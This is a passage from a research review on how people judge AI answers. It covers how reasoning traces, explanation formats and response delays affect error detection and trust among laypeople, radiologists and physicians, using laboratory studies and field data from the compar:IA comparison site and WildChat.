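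In Palod and colleagues' study, people judged 60.4% of answers correctly with two-sided arguments and the same share with full traces, compared with 53.8% when they saw the answer alone. The paper calls two-sided arguments the only format that really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but these figures don't separate the two formats that clearly. Traces led people to accept more right answers, while two-sided arguments also led them to reject somewhat more wrong ones. Rejecting wrong answers matters more where accepting an error would do serious harm, but the effect amounts to about seven judgments in a hundred.

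The two-sided text could be up to twice as long as the one-sided argument, yet people accepted fewer answers after reading it (57.3% against 66.0%). At least in this experiment, the content of the additional text mattered more than its length.

### What readers miss in a trace

Reading a trace protects an overseer only if they notice what is wrong with it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice errors in an AI model's reasoning. Each of 800 people saw one everyday moral situation in pictures and words, along with the model's reasoning and verdict. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and damaged the rest by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail.

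| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

About two thirds of people noticed a contradiction or invented information, but only 39.4% noticed a missing step. Even that figure overstates detection, because 15.5% of people reported an error when there was none. Missing steps were also the most common fault in reasoning that six AI models produced without tampering. People who missed an error trusted the system almost as much as people who had read intact reasoning.

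A confident tone made errors harder to spot. People noticed 50.4% of the errors when the reasoning used words like "might" and "perhaps", and 40.5% when it used words like "clearly" and "definitely". Their stated trust barely changed, so asking them how much they trusted the system wouldn't have revealed the problem.

Park and colleagues didn't vary length, but their results suggest one way a long trace could reassure a careful reader. Someone who checks it sentence by sentence may not notice a missing step, because the omission leaves no false sentence. AI models had similar trouble when checking the same reasoning. One checker found 31% of the missing steps when told to look for errors in general and 79% when given a list of error types, without raising more false alarms. Human overseers might benefit from a similar checklist, though the experiment didn't test this.

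People also misread how the parts of a trace relate to each other. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether one sentence in a trace influenced a later one by deleting the first, having the model regenerate the second, and checking whether its meaning changed. They then showed 80 people the trace with four earlier sentences marked and asked which one had influenced the later sentence.

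In one example, a man runs 60-metre sprints, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The earlier sentence that gives the distance is an obvious choice, but deleting it changed nothing, presumably because the model could still read the distance in the question.

Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and nobody reached 50%. The most popular choice was right on about 40% of questions. Spending longer on a question didn't help, nor did a background in science or experience with AI.

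The experiment by Levy and colleagues undermines the impression that reading every line of a trace reveals how the model got to its answer. But the test is demanding, and failing it doesn't mean that people can't judge answers. Deleting a sentence can change the next line of a trace without affecting the result, and the models had solved all of the problems correctly.

Raw traces are also mentally demanding to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) had separate groups of 25 people rate different kinds of reasoning text on five-point scales. For understanding the reasoning, R1's raw traces scored 3.46, and summaries of under 100 words scored 4.55. For mental demand, the traces scored 4.65 and the summaries 2.87.

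Tired readers may start to skim, and according to the persuasion research, quantity is most persuasive when people skim. But a trace that is hard to follow can also make people less likely to accept the answer. Participants in the exam experiment said whether each trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They accepted 86.7% of answers when it had and 35.6% when it hadn't. Most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so difficulty following a trace was a useful warning, and participants judged these answers more accurately than the others (66.7% against 55.8%). Feeling that they had understood a trace led them to accept too many answers.

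### Doctors and other professional reviewers

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public with no special training. Much of the research on professional reviewers concerns clinicians, and little of it tests length directly, though some allows a comparison between texts of similar length.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases with scans. One group worked alone. The others saw output from GPT-4, which was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a step-by-step explanation of one diagnosis. The last column of the table shows how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI when the AI was wrong. Where there are two figures, the first is for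 cases with a correct explanation and the second for cases with an incorrect one.

| Format | Average words | AI's first choice right | Gain over working alone | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 63 | 75% | 5.0 points | 25.0%, 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 209 | 65% | 2.5 points | 63.3%, 80.0% |
| Step by step | 189 | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed wrong advice at least twice as often with the ranked list as with the step-by-step explanation, although the two were about equally long. The step-by-step explanation was three times as long as the bare diagnosis, but it did not clearly lead radiologists to follow more wrong diagnoses. Length can't explain this pattern, but format might.

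The comparison has weaknesses. The AI was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, and not always on the same ones. A radiologist might also arrive at the AI's wrong diagnosis independently. The step-by-step group had better advice, which accounts for some of its lead. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases on which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the advantage was no longer significant. It shrank to 4.6 points but persisted when they adjusted for the length of the advice and the time radiologists took.

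Signs of support other than length, such as cited sources, can strongly affect doctors' answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone, then see an AI system's answer with its sources and revise their own if they wished. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

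Physicians gave up their own answers more often when they thought at least one source supported the AI's answer. When the physician had been wrong and the AI was right, they switched in 77% of cases where they saw such support and 34% where they didn't. When the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases where they saw support, compared with 23 of 25 where they didn't. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign this support at random, so the sources may not have caused all of the difference. Physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may have read the sources more generously.

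Other studies also find that clinicians accept much incorrect advice, though they are better than chance at spotting it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study in which most participants were nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations and rejected about one in six of the correct ones. The gap between their acceptance rates for correct and incorrect recommendations was wider than in any condition of the exam experiment.

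Reviews of the medical research find that explanations have no consistent effect. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports that explanations often raised clinicians' trust in good systems and lowered it in poor ones, but sometimes led clinicians to accept incorrect advice. Of the 57 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 11 found that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. Three of those 11 also found some overreliance or similar bias, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

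A longer explanation may make clinicians trust an answer less, even if it would impress a layperson. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a review that found that clear, concise explanations can raise clinicians' trust, while confusing or mentally taxing ones can lower it.

It isn't clear how far any of this applies to other professions. Programmers can often run code to see whether it works, so they have less need to judge it by the reasoning that came with it. A lawyer reviewing an AI-written contract can't test it that way and may be in a position more like the radiologist's.

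## Laboratory studies of how people judge slower answers

Many overseers never open a model's reasoning trace, but they still have to wait for its answers. In laboratory studies, a longer wait sometimes raises people's opinion of a machine's output and sometimes lowers it.

The researchers in these studies chose the delays, so the delays were unrelated to the quality of the answers, and participants would have judged best by ignoring them. With a real reasoning model, the delay does give some information about quality, because long traces on mathematics problems are more often wrong.

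### The effort heuristic

The *effort heuristic* is the habit of judging a product's quality by the effort that seems to have gone into it. According to the encyclopedia article *Effort heuristic*, Kruger, Wirtz, Van Boven and Altermatt tested it in 2004 by varying what participants believed about the work behind a poem, paintings, and medieval arms and armour.

In the poem experiment, half the participants heard that the poem had taken 4 hours to write, and the other half heard 18 hours. The second group rated it more highly and thought it was worth more money, according to the online magazine Big Think. In the painting experiment, each participant judged two paintings by the same artist. Some heard that the first had taken 18 hours and the second 4, and others heard the reverse. According to Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic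 (but not human) predictions*, people thought more highly of whichever painting had supposedly taken longer.

If people judge AI in the same way, slow answers should impress them, because a long wait suggests a lot of work. Dolan (2025) reports in *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones* that people prefer deliberate thinkers to intuitive ones even when both get accurate results, which supports this prediction.

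The original evidence has only partly held up. Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023) repeated the poem and painting experiments in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*. According to FORRT's replication database entry, *The effort heuristic*, the painting result held, the poem result did not, and a revised poem experiment gave mixed results. One possible reason for the difference is that people who judged the paintings heard two different times and could compare them, while people who judged the poem heard only one, and few readers know whether 18 hours is long for a poem.

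How people interpret effort also depends on what they believe about the work. In *Of great art and untalented artists*, Cho and Schwarz (2008) reminded some participants that good art takes effort and others that it takes talent, and the reminder changed what they concluded from an artist's effort. An overseer might likewise see a slow answer as a sign of careful work or of a system that isn't very good.

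### The labor illusion

In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) separated waiting from the appearance of effort, using simulated websites, most of them for booking flights. In one version, people saw only a progress bar while they waited. In another, they also saw which airlines' sites the service was searching and the fares as they came in. Everyone then got the same flights.

In the first experiment, 266 people waited between 0 and 60 seconds. Ratings of the service's value generally fell as the wait grew, but at every length they were higher when people could see the work (an average of 5.36 out of 7, against 4.96 when they couldn't). In a later experiment, people rated the service at 4.76 when results were instant, 3.82 after watching a bare progress bar for 30 seconds, and 5.13 after watching the search for 30 seconds.

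Buell and Norton also had 118 people try two competing sites, one instant and one slow, and choose between them. The table shows how many chose the slow one.

| Wait on the slow site | Work visible | Progress bar only |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 62% | 42% |
| 60 seconds | 63% | 23% |

Most people preferred to wait for identical flights if they could watch the search. Buell and Norton call this the *labor illusion*. They argue that visible work makes people feel the company has made an effort for them, and that their gratitude raises their opinion of the service.

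Seeing the work seemed to affect people's ratings more than the amount of work did. Showing the search raised ratings from 4.46 to 4.89. When the site searched 36 sources instead of 3, people noticed the difference, but their ratings didn't rise significantly.

Visible work can also lower people's ratings of a service. On a simulated dating site, people who watched a 15-second search and then got an attractive match rated the service at 4.06, compared with 3.34 for those who got the same match instantly, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When the match was unattractive, the search lowered the rating from 3.24 to 2.47. People seem less forgiving of a poor result after watching the service work to produce it.

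These experiments suggest that people will rate an AI answer more highly for being slow if the interface shows the work, as a scrolling trace or a list of searches does. A blinking cursor is closer to the bare progress bar, which lowered the travel site's rating by nearly a full point. But Buell and Norton asked participants for opinions of a service, such as its quality and their willingness to pay, and did not ask whether a result was correct.

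### Slow people and slow algorithms

Efendić and colleagues ran seven studies with 1,928 people in total. They asked directly about accuracy and found that participants judged slower answers to be more accurate when they came from a person but less accurate when they came from an algorithm.

In the first two studies, participants imagined that they worked in university admissions or in sales and consulted either a colleague or a statistical algorithm called StatCast about how students or products would do. Each participant read about six predictions, three that arrived quickly ("immediately", for example) and three that arrived slowly ("after a long pause"), but didn't experience the delays. In both studies, people rated a colleague's slow predictions as more accurate than the quick ones, but rated the algorithm's slow predictions as less accurate. They were also more willing to use the predictions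 they rated higher.

The table gives average ratings out of 7 from three later studies. The football ratings combine accuracy with persuasiveness.

| Task | Source | Quick | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| Sales | Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |
| Football results | Algorithm | 4.68 | 4.06 |
| Football results, with bonus | Algorithm | 4.84 | 4.05 |

In the sales task, slowness raised the colleague's rating by 1.5 points and lowered the algorithm's by only 0.2. The slow algorithm was rated nearly as highly as the slow colleague. Slowness lowered the algorithm's rating more in the football task, for which Efendić and colleagues used real forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight.

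In the first football study, each of the 236 participants saw either only quick predictions or only slow ones. The gap between the two groups' ratings grew from 0.44 points on the first of 12 matches to 0.78 on the last, because ratings of slow predictions fell while ratings of quick ones hardly changed. This matters for AI because people who use a chatbot every day have plenty of time to develop an attitude to its delays.

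Another study asked 200 people how likely they were to disregard the algorithm and ask a colleague instead. The average was 3.90 after a slow prediction and 3.48 after a quick one. A separate group of 50 people, who heard nothing about timing, averaged 3.54. Slowness therefore seems to have reduced people's trust in the algorithm somewhat, but speed did not increase it.

The last study tested reliance as well as opinion. Participants saw a response time for each of the algorithm's 12 predictions, either quick (0.9 to 2.9 seconds) or slow (10.9 to 12.9 seconds). They then picked three predictions and earned £0.05 for each one that came true. Quick predictions made up 63.5% of the 600 picks, although the researchers had assigned the times at random. The preference was stronger among Americans (67.6%) than among British participants (59.3%), who knew more about the league. People may rely more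 on response time when they have less other information.

Giving the time in seconds also addresses a possible problem with some of the earlier studies, which described slow predictions with phrases like "with a substantial lag". People might have reacted to the fault this wording suggests instead of the time. A number is more neutral, and the penalty for slow predictions remained. The sample is a weaker part of the study. Of 349 people who took the survey, 149 failed the attention check or didn't finish. The researchers also abandoned a planned rule to exclude people who took too long, because it would have removed almost half of the remaining 200.

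### When effort counts as a sign of quality

Efendić and colleagues explain the difference between people and algorithms by how hard the task seems for each. They argue that a slow response suggests effort in both cases, but that effort counts as a sign of quality only when the task seems to require it.

In the sales study, which had 486 participants, about 81% thought that predicting sales was difficult for a person, and 79% thought it was easy for an algorithm. Participants rated slow predictions as more effortful whether they came from a colleague or an algorithm. When they thought a colleague had worked harder, they also thought the prediction was more accurate, but perceived effort and perceived accuracy were unrelated for the algorithm.

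This explains why people didn't rate the algorithm's slow predictions higher than its quick ones, but not why they rated them lower. If effort made no difference to how people judged the algorithm, they should have rated both the same. Efendić and colleagues recognize this gap and suggest people may take slowness as a sign of a software fault.

Earlier research suggests another explanation, that people may take slowness as a sign of doubt. In one experiment by Critcher and colleagues, participants read about two people who each found a wallet and kept the cash, and judged the one who took longer to decide less dishonest, apparently because the delay suggested an inner conflict. Efendić and colleagues argue that people in their studies can't mainly have been thinking of doubt, because if so, a colleague's slow predictions would have looked worse. That is a good argument about colleagues, but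 people may still have taken an algorithm's slowness as a sign of trouble.

To test the role of difficulty directly, the researchers told 200 people, across two versions of the experiment, how many facts were available for each prediction. Predictions with nine or ten facts were easy, and those with one or two were very difficult. On difficult predictions, people rated slow responses as more accurate than quick ones. On easy predictions, they rated slow responses as less accurate in one version and about as accurate in the other.

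Efendić and colleagues conclude that difficulty matters more than whether a person or an algorithm makes the prediction, but their evidence is incomplete because these results average over both sources. Slow colleagues still gained from their slowness in both versions, while slow algorithms did not. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that people give an algorithm credit for taking longer on a hard problem. It also made predictions hard by withholding facts, which longer calculation can't supply. A difficult proof or a long contract is hard in a different way, and more work may well help.

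The researchers did not always find a penalty for slow algorithms. In one of two additional studies in the paper's supplement, when they described the source as having average expertise, people rated slow predictions as more accurate for algorithms too. When they described it as an expert, speed made no difference.

### Slower advice that people used more

Two other experiments on algorithmic advice found benefits from slower responses. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, started from the idea that quick responses are useful in a word processor but may be less desirable when an algorithm advises on serious decisions such as parole. In their experiment, slower algorithms led people to follow good advice more often and bad advice somewhat less often.

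A simple effort heuristic wouldn't produce this result. Suppose people see 100 pieces of good advice and 100 pieces of bad advice. The table uses invented numbers to show how many of each they might follow under three possible reactions to a slow algorithm.

| Reaction | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| None (quick algorithm) | 70 | 50 |
| Credit for effort | 80 | 60 |
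| Suspicion of slowness | 60 | 40 |
| Closer evaluation | 75 | 45 |

Credit and suspicion change how much advice people follow, but the gap between how much good and bad advice they follow stays at 20. Only closer evaluation widens that gap. The result from Park, Barber and colleagues fits the last row, closer evaluation, which suggests that the extra time helped people think about the advice.

*The Role of Response Time for Algorithm Aversion in Fast and Slow Thinking Tasks* (Lebedeva, Kornowicz and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on *algorithm aversion*, people's reluctance to use an algorithm's advice. The researchers paid 116 students to complete tasks with advice from an AI system that responded either quickly or slowly. Some tasks called for quick, intuitive thinking and others for slow, deliberate thinking. Students showed less aversion when the system responded slowly, on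 both kinds of task.

This is close to the opposite of what Efendić and colleagues found, but it isn't clear that the students judged any better. Lower aversion means that people made more use of the advice, which helps when the advice is good and hurts when it is bad. Either credit for effort or closer evaluation could have lowered the students' aversion.

### Waiting for a chatbot's first word

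Forecasting algorithms are a poor proxy for chatbots, which converse and write. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 American adults who regularly used AI assistants a chatbot in a window that looked much like ChatGPT. The first word of each reply appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the participant's group. The rest of the reply then appeared at the same speed for everyone.

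The replies came from GPT-4o, which has no separate reasoning stage. The system held the text back until the delay ended. While people waited, they saw a pulsing cursor with no label such as "thinking".

Each participant did three tasks. Half of the participants created something, such as a slogan, and the other half worked on advice, such as how to help a coworker who struggled to focus at home. At the end, all participants rated the replies on seven qualities, from 1 to 7.

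Thoughtfulness ratings rose from 5.76 in the 2-second group to 6.09 in the 9-second group and 6.11 in the 20-second group. Usefulness ratings rose from 6.19 at 2 seconds to 6.44 at 9 seconds, but the 20-second group's rating didn't differ significantly from either. The wait had no significant effect on the other five ratings, including trustworthiness.

The researchers also found no effect of the wait on how often people sent prompts, edited them, regenerated replies, or copied or pasted text. People sent five or six prompts on average even when they had to wait 20 seconds each time. These counts are only a rough measure of reliance, though, since someone who copies a reply may still check or rewrite it.

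The comments suggest why thoughtfulness rose. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. The largest group, about 45%, said the delay made little or no difference to them. About 14% suspected a technical problem, most often after 20-second waits and in the advice tasks.

In Tan and colleagues' experiment, people who waited longer found the replies more thoughtful but did not trust them significantly more. The results therefore don't support the warning in Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better* that people "may place undue trust in slower systems". Nor do they support the similar worry that Tan and colleagues raise. The experiment also couldn't measure whether anyone's confidence was misplaced, because there were no right or wrong replies.

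Even the two positive results need some caution. The difference in thoughtfulness, a third of a point, is small, about a third of a standard deviation. With seven ratings tested, one or two may be significant by chance, and a common correction would require a p-value below about 0.007. Thoughtfulness only just reaches that level (p = 0.007), and usefulness does not (p = 0.028). The paper describes 9 seconds as a sweet spot and suggests that designers could tune delays, but its evidence that 9 seconds is better than 20 is weak.

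The researchers also excluded 69 of the 309 participants with valid logs after the experiment, 63 of them because they had typically waited more than 20% longer than intended. That rule is much stricter for short waits. Half a second too long was enough to remove someone from the 2-second group, while people in the 20-second group could wait up to 4 seconds too long. If the rule mainly removed people with slow connections from the 2-second group, the remaining groups may have differed in more than how long they waited.

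### Visible thinking in support chatbots

Most commercial chatbots show something more informative than a cursor while users wait. Cox and colleagues ran a support-chatbot experiment with 234 participants. One group saw a five-second panel of "thinking" that stressed emotional support, another saw one that stressed expertise, and a third saw no panel.

| Rating | No thinking | Emotional support | Expertise |
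|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional responsiveness (0 to 100) | 35.2 | 49.1 | 39.2 |
| Understanding and trust (0 to 100) | 61.7 | 65.4 | 71.6 |
| Warmth (1 to 7) | 4.01 | 4.71 | 4.22 |
| Competence (1 to 7) | 5.19 | 5.29 | 5.58 |

People who saw the expertise text scored the chatbot about 10 points higher on understanding and trust than people who saw no thinking. Only one of the four questions behind that score was about trust. The other three were about whether the chatbot understood the person's goals, needs and intentions, so the result doesn't clearly contradict Tan and colleagues, who did not find an increase in trust. The differences in competence scores were not statistically significant.

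Only the two thinking groups had the extra five seconds, so comparing them with the third group can't separate the effect of the wait from that of the text. But the two thinking groups waited equally long, and the score for emotional responsiveness was clearly higher with the emotional text (49.1 against 39.2). The panel's text therefore affected the score, whether or not the pause did too.

In their comments, participants interpreted the pause in different ways. One participant in the expertise group said that the chatbot "took some time to think through my problem", while another participant was irritated by how long it took. Cox and colleagues generated the panel's text with a separate prompt, so it did not show how they had produced the advice.

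Some people who had seen the emotional text were disappointed, because it led them to expect a more personal reply than they got. Users of the dating site reacted similarly when a visible search was followed by an unattractive match. If a display suggests great care, people may judge an ordinary answer more harshly.

### What could reconcile the results

Part of the disagreement arises because the experiments measured different things. Tan and colleagues found that slow replies seemed more thoughtful, while Efendić and colleagues found that slow predictions seemed less accurate. In the sales study, people thought the slow algorithm had made more effort but still rated its predictions as slightly less accurate. An overseer could likewise find a slow answer more thoughtful without being more confident that it is right. Trustworthiness, the rating in Tan and colleagues' study that comes closest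 to a judgment of accuracy, didn't change significantly.

This doesn't explain the experiment by Lebedeva and colleagues, which studied the use of advice, as some of the studies by Efendić and colleagues did, but found the opposite. The type of task may explain the difference, since people may accept delays more readily when a task seems to call for thought, but two experiments offer little support for this. Lebedeva and colleagues found that long response times went with lower aversion on both intuitive and deliberate tasks, and Tan and colleagues found no sign that the effect of waiting differed between creative tasks and advice.

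People's expectations of the machine are a more promising explanation. StatCast was a statistical algorithm, and most people expect a computer to calculate instantly. Tan and colleagues cite research in which users of image generators took longer waits as a sign that the AI was "thinking harder", and sometimes rated identical images more highly after a longer wait. They also cite a study of web search in which people, who are used to instant results, preferred the page that loaded faster. Buell and Norton similarly suggest that the benefit of visible work began to fade after 30 seconds on the travel site but after only 15 on the dating site because people expect flight searches to take longer.

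If so, people may give reasoning models more credit for slowness than they gave StatCast, because companies present these models as systems that think before they answer. These expectations could also change with experience. People who see mistakes after long waits may become suspicious of long waits, and people who get used to fast models may see any long wait as a fault. Researchers could test the effect of expectations directly by showing people the same answers after the same delays, telling some that the source is a statistical formula and others that it is a reasoning model.

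Waiting could also matter because it gives people time to form their own view before they see the advice. In the studies by Efendić and colleagues, people read about a delay but didn't sit through it, so slowness could act only as a signal. Time to reflect would explain why slower algorithms helped people separate good advice from bad in the experiment by Park, Barber and colleagues. It probably explains little of the chatbot results, because only five people, all in the 9-second groups, reported using the pause productively, for example to plan their next question.

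Researchers could separate the effect of having time to think from the effect of seeing the machine take longer by changing when people wait. One group would wait 20 seconds for an answer. A second would get the answer immediately but have to wait 20 seconds before accepting or rejecting it. A third would not wait at all. Half of the answers would be wrong. If the second group judged the answers as well as the first, the benefit would come from having time to think, and the machine wouldn't need to be slow. If only the first group accepted more answers, right and wrong alike, people would be trusting answers more because the machine took longer.

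## Votes and behaviour in deployed chatbots

Researchers can test laboratory results against records of real chatbot use, where people ask their own questions and leave when they like instead of working on set tasks. In votes on one public comparison website, people preferred answers that appeared on screen word by word to the same answers shown all at once. They showed no detectable preference for answers that took longer to write, and after very long waits they were less likely to ask anything else.

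### A hidden lottery on a public website

compar:IA is a website where the French government lets anyone compare AI models. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor can vote for one answer or declare a tie. The site then reveals which models they were. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, report that visitors had cast more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. They also warn that visitors may take a fast answer as more fluent or reliable and mark down a slow one, whatever the answers say.

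Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, tested that expectation using a cost-saving feature that the site added in March 2026. When a visitor asked an opening question, the software did the following for each of the two models:

1. It drew a random number to decide whether to look for a stored answer.
2. If the draw said yes, it searched for answers that the same model had recently given to the same question.
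3. If it found any, it showed one of them at random. Otherwise, the model wrote a new answer, which appeared on screen as the model produced it.

The developers meant to release stored answers in small pieces with short pauses so the answers would look new, but a bug shortened the pauses. The median stored answer filled its side of the screen in 0.3 seconds, while the median new answer to the same set of questions took 4.3 seconds.

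The site showed neither answer until both models had begun, so visitors still had to wait at the start even if an answer was stored. After that, the lottery mainly affected how the text appeared.

### The same words, judged differently

Stored answers, which appeared instantly, won only 22% of the 474 votes that picked a winner between a stored answer and a new one. When Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same question, they found that instant display lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points (standard error 4.4).

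To rule out the possibility that stored answers were slightly worse or out of date, the researchers found 265 texts that had won or lost votes in both forms, first as a new answer for one visitor and later as a stored answer for another. On average, the same text won 57% of these votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Leaving out questions that depend on the date also barely changed the main estimate.

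Visitors could attach labels such as "complete" or "incorrect" to their votes. The table shows how instant display changed the results, in percentage points. For the labels, the figures are changes in the gap between an answer and its rival.

| Outcome | Same question, random draw | Identical text |
|---|---|---|
| Won the vote | −25.8 | −27.3 |
| "Complete" | −21.0 | −23.2 |
| "Superficial" | +12.7 | +12.2 |
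| "Incorrect" | +8.0 | +7.0 |

The last row matters most for an overseer. Voters called the same words incorrect more often when they appeared at once, even though a text's speed has no bearing on whether it is correct. Only 5.8% of voters on average used the label, and they chose it along with their vote, so some may have been justifying a preference rather than reporting an error they had found.

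The difference also does not show which display led to better judgments, because nobody graded the answers. If many of the 265 texts contained errors, visitors who saw them appear at once may have been right more often. The votes are even less like judgments of correctness, because a visitor can prefer an answer for its tone, clarity or detail.

Many of the questions were also trivial. An answer could enter the lottery only if someone had recently asked the same model the same question, and the ten most common questions accounted for 62% of eligible answers. A typical one asked for the capital of France. But more than half of the votes in the main analysis were on pairs of answers that averaged over 1,500 characters. The penalty for those pairs was 48.1 points, compared with 19.1 for the shortest pairs, but a separate test found no clear trend with length. The safest reading is that the penalty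 isn't confined to trivial questions. It might still be smaller for the hard, one-off questions on which an overseer most needs good judgment.

### Why instant answers lost

Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that people give credit for work they can see, as in the labor illusion, and an answer that appears in a fraction of a second seems to have taken no work. The other is that gradual text is easier to follow, while people may skim a block of text that appears all at once or take it for a stock reply.

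The votes could mean that gradual text benefits from apparent effort or that it is just easier to read. To separate these explanations, the researchers propose showing everyone text at the same pace but telling half of the readers that software sets the pace, regardless of how much work the model did. This warning should weaken the benefit if it comes from apparent effort, but make little difference if it comes from easier reading.

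Some of the penalty for stored answers comes from contrast with the answer beside them. Visitors could also give each answer a thumbs-up, which they did 5.6% of the time when both answers were new. The rate was 3.0 points lower for a stored answer beside a new one, but only 1.4 points lower when both were stored. Users of an ordinary chatbot see one answer at a time, so the penalty there may be closer to 1.4 points.

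The lottery didn't vary reasoning length, and traces for stored and new answers to the same question were nearly equal in length. compar:IA shows a reasoning model's trace in a panel above the answer, and a stored trace appeared all at once, as a stored answer did. The experiment therefore shows that the way text appears can change how people judge it, but it can't show whether they would have preferred a longer trace.

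### How busy servers separate waiting from content

The lottery compares gradual text with instant text, so it doesn't show whether gradual text gains anything by taking longer. Simply comparing fast and slow answers wouldn't show this either, because long answers take more time to write and strong reasoning models tend to be slow.

Chen and colleagues dealt with this in two steps, using 324,029 conversations in which both answers were new. First, they measured how slow each answer was for its content:

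$$s = \ln\frac{t}{\hat{t}}$$

Here $t$ is the time the answer took, and $\hat{t}$ is the time the same model typically took in the same month to produce the same amounts of answer text and reasoning. If an answer that typically takes 20 seconds took 40, then $s = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$. One log unit, $s = 1$, means the answer took about 2.7 times as long as usual.

An answer could still be slow because of the question. So in the second step they used only the slowness they could predict from how the same model was performing for other visitors that day. When a company's servers are busy, every visitor's answers slow down, whatever the visitor asked. Comparing busy and quiet days is therefore close to running an experiment in which researchers set the waiting time.

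The experiment is imperfect. The models produced slightly less reasoning text on busy days, so congestion may have changed the answers a little as well as delaying them.

### Slow answers gained no votes

An answer that took one log unit longer than usual was 0.2 percentage points more likely to win. When the researchers used only the delays from congestion, it was 2.9 points less likely to win. Neither estimate differs clearly from zero. For a doubling of the wait, the congestion data are compatible with anything from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4, which rules out a large reward for slowness but not a small penalty.

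This analysis is the closest the votes come to testing whether people take a long wait as a sign of a better answer, and there is no evidence that they do. But the measure of slowness excludes any extra time spent reasoning. If a model reasons for a minute and displays a long trace, visitors might react to the trace in a way that this analysis can't detect.

### Slow answers and follow-up questions

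Longer waits made visitors less likely to ask a second question. On average, 23.1% asked one, and that share fell by 1.8 percentage points for each log unit of slowness, or about 1.3 points for each doubling of the wait. Estimates were similar when they used only differences in waiting time due to congestion, and when they compared the same visitor's faster and slower conversations.

Nearly all of the drop in the share of visitors who asked a second question came after the longest waits. The table groups conversations by how slow the answers were for their content and compares that share in each group with the share in the fastest tenth.

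| Conversations | Median wait | Difference in follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest eight tenths | 10 to 40 seconds | under 0.5 points |
| Ninth tenth | 55 seconds | −0.9 points |
| Slowest tenth | 111 seconds | −3.6 points |

A vote between two answers can't measure the harm of a long wait when both are slow. If each takes two minutes, neither has an advantage, but the visitor may still give up on the site.

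Impatience seems a better explanation than satisfaction for why visitors stopped asking questions. A good answer can also end a conversation, but a busy server shouldn't make an answer more complete. However, impatience with a service is weak evidence of whether people believe its answers.

### The same test in everyday ChatGPT use

People visit compar:IA to compare models, so they may behave unusually there. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on WildChat, a collection of conversations that users agreed to have recorded in return for free access to ChatGPT. The sample has 4,378,514 replies from April 2023 to July 2025. WildChat has no votes, so it shows only whether users sent another message.

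Users sent another message after 39.2% of replies. The researchers compared models in use during the same hour so that the time of day would not distort the results. Each unit of slowness, measured on a slightly different scale, lowered the chance of another message by 1.3 percentage points, or by 1.8 when the researchers used only congestion.

The replication is weaker than these averages suggest. The congestion effect was clear for the older GPT-3.5 models, at −1.9 points, but for GPT-4-class models and o1 it was +1.3 points with a standard error of 1.4, which is no evidence of a loss. The timing also differed from that in compar:IA. WildChat's median reply took only 6 seconds, and most of the decline came between the fastest tenth of replies and the next-fastest, not after the longest waits.

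### Where the field and the laboratory disagree

These results conflict most clearly with those of Efendić and colleagues, whose participants rated an algorithm's slow predictions as less accurate than its quick ones. On compar:IA, the quickest answers did worst, and voters were more likely to call them incorrect. The kind of output may explain the difference. A sales forecast is a single figure, so people learn nothing from the delay except how long the algorithm took. Chatbot users can also watch an answer being written, unless it is displayed all at once. Among compar:IA answers that appeared gradually, the results don't rule out a small penalty for slowness, which wouldn't contradict the forecasting studies.

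In the chatbot experiment by Tan and colleagues, longer waits made replies seem slightly more thoughtful but not significantly more trustworthy. This result is easier to reconcile with the votes. The experiment delayed only the first word, while congestion lengthened the total time to the last word.

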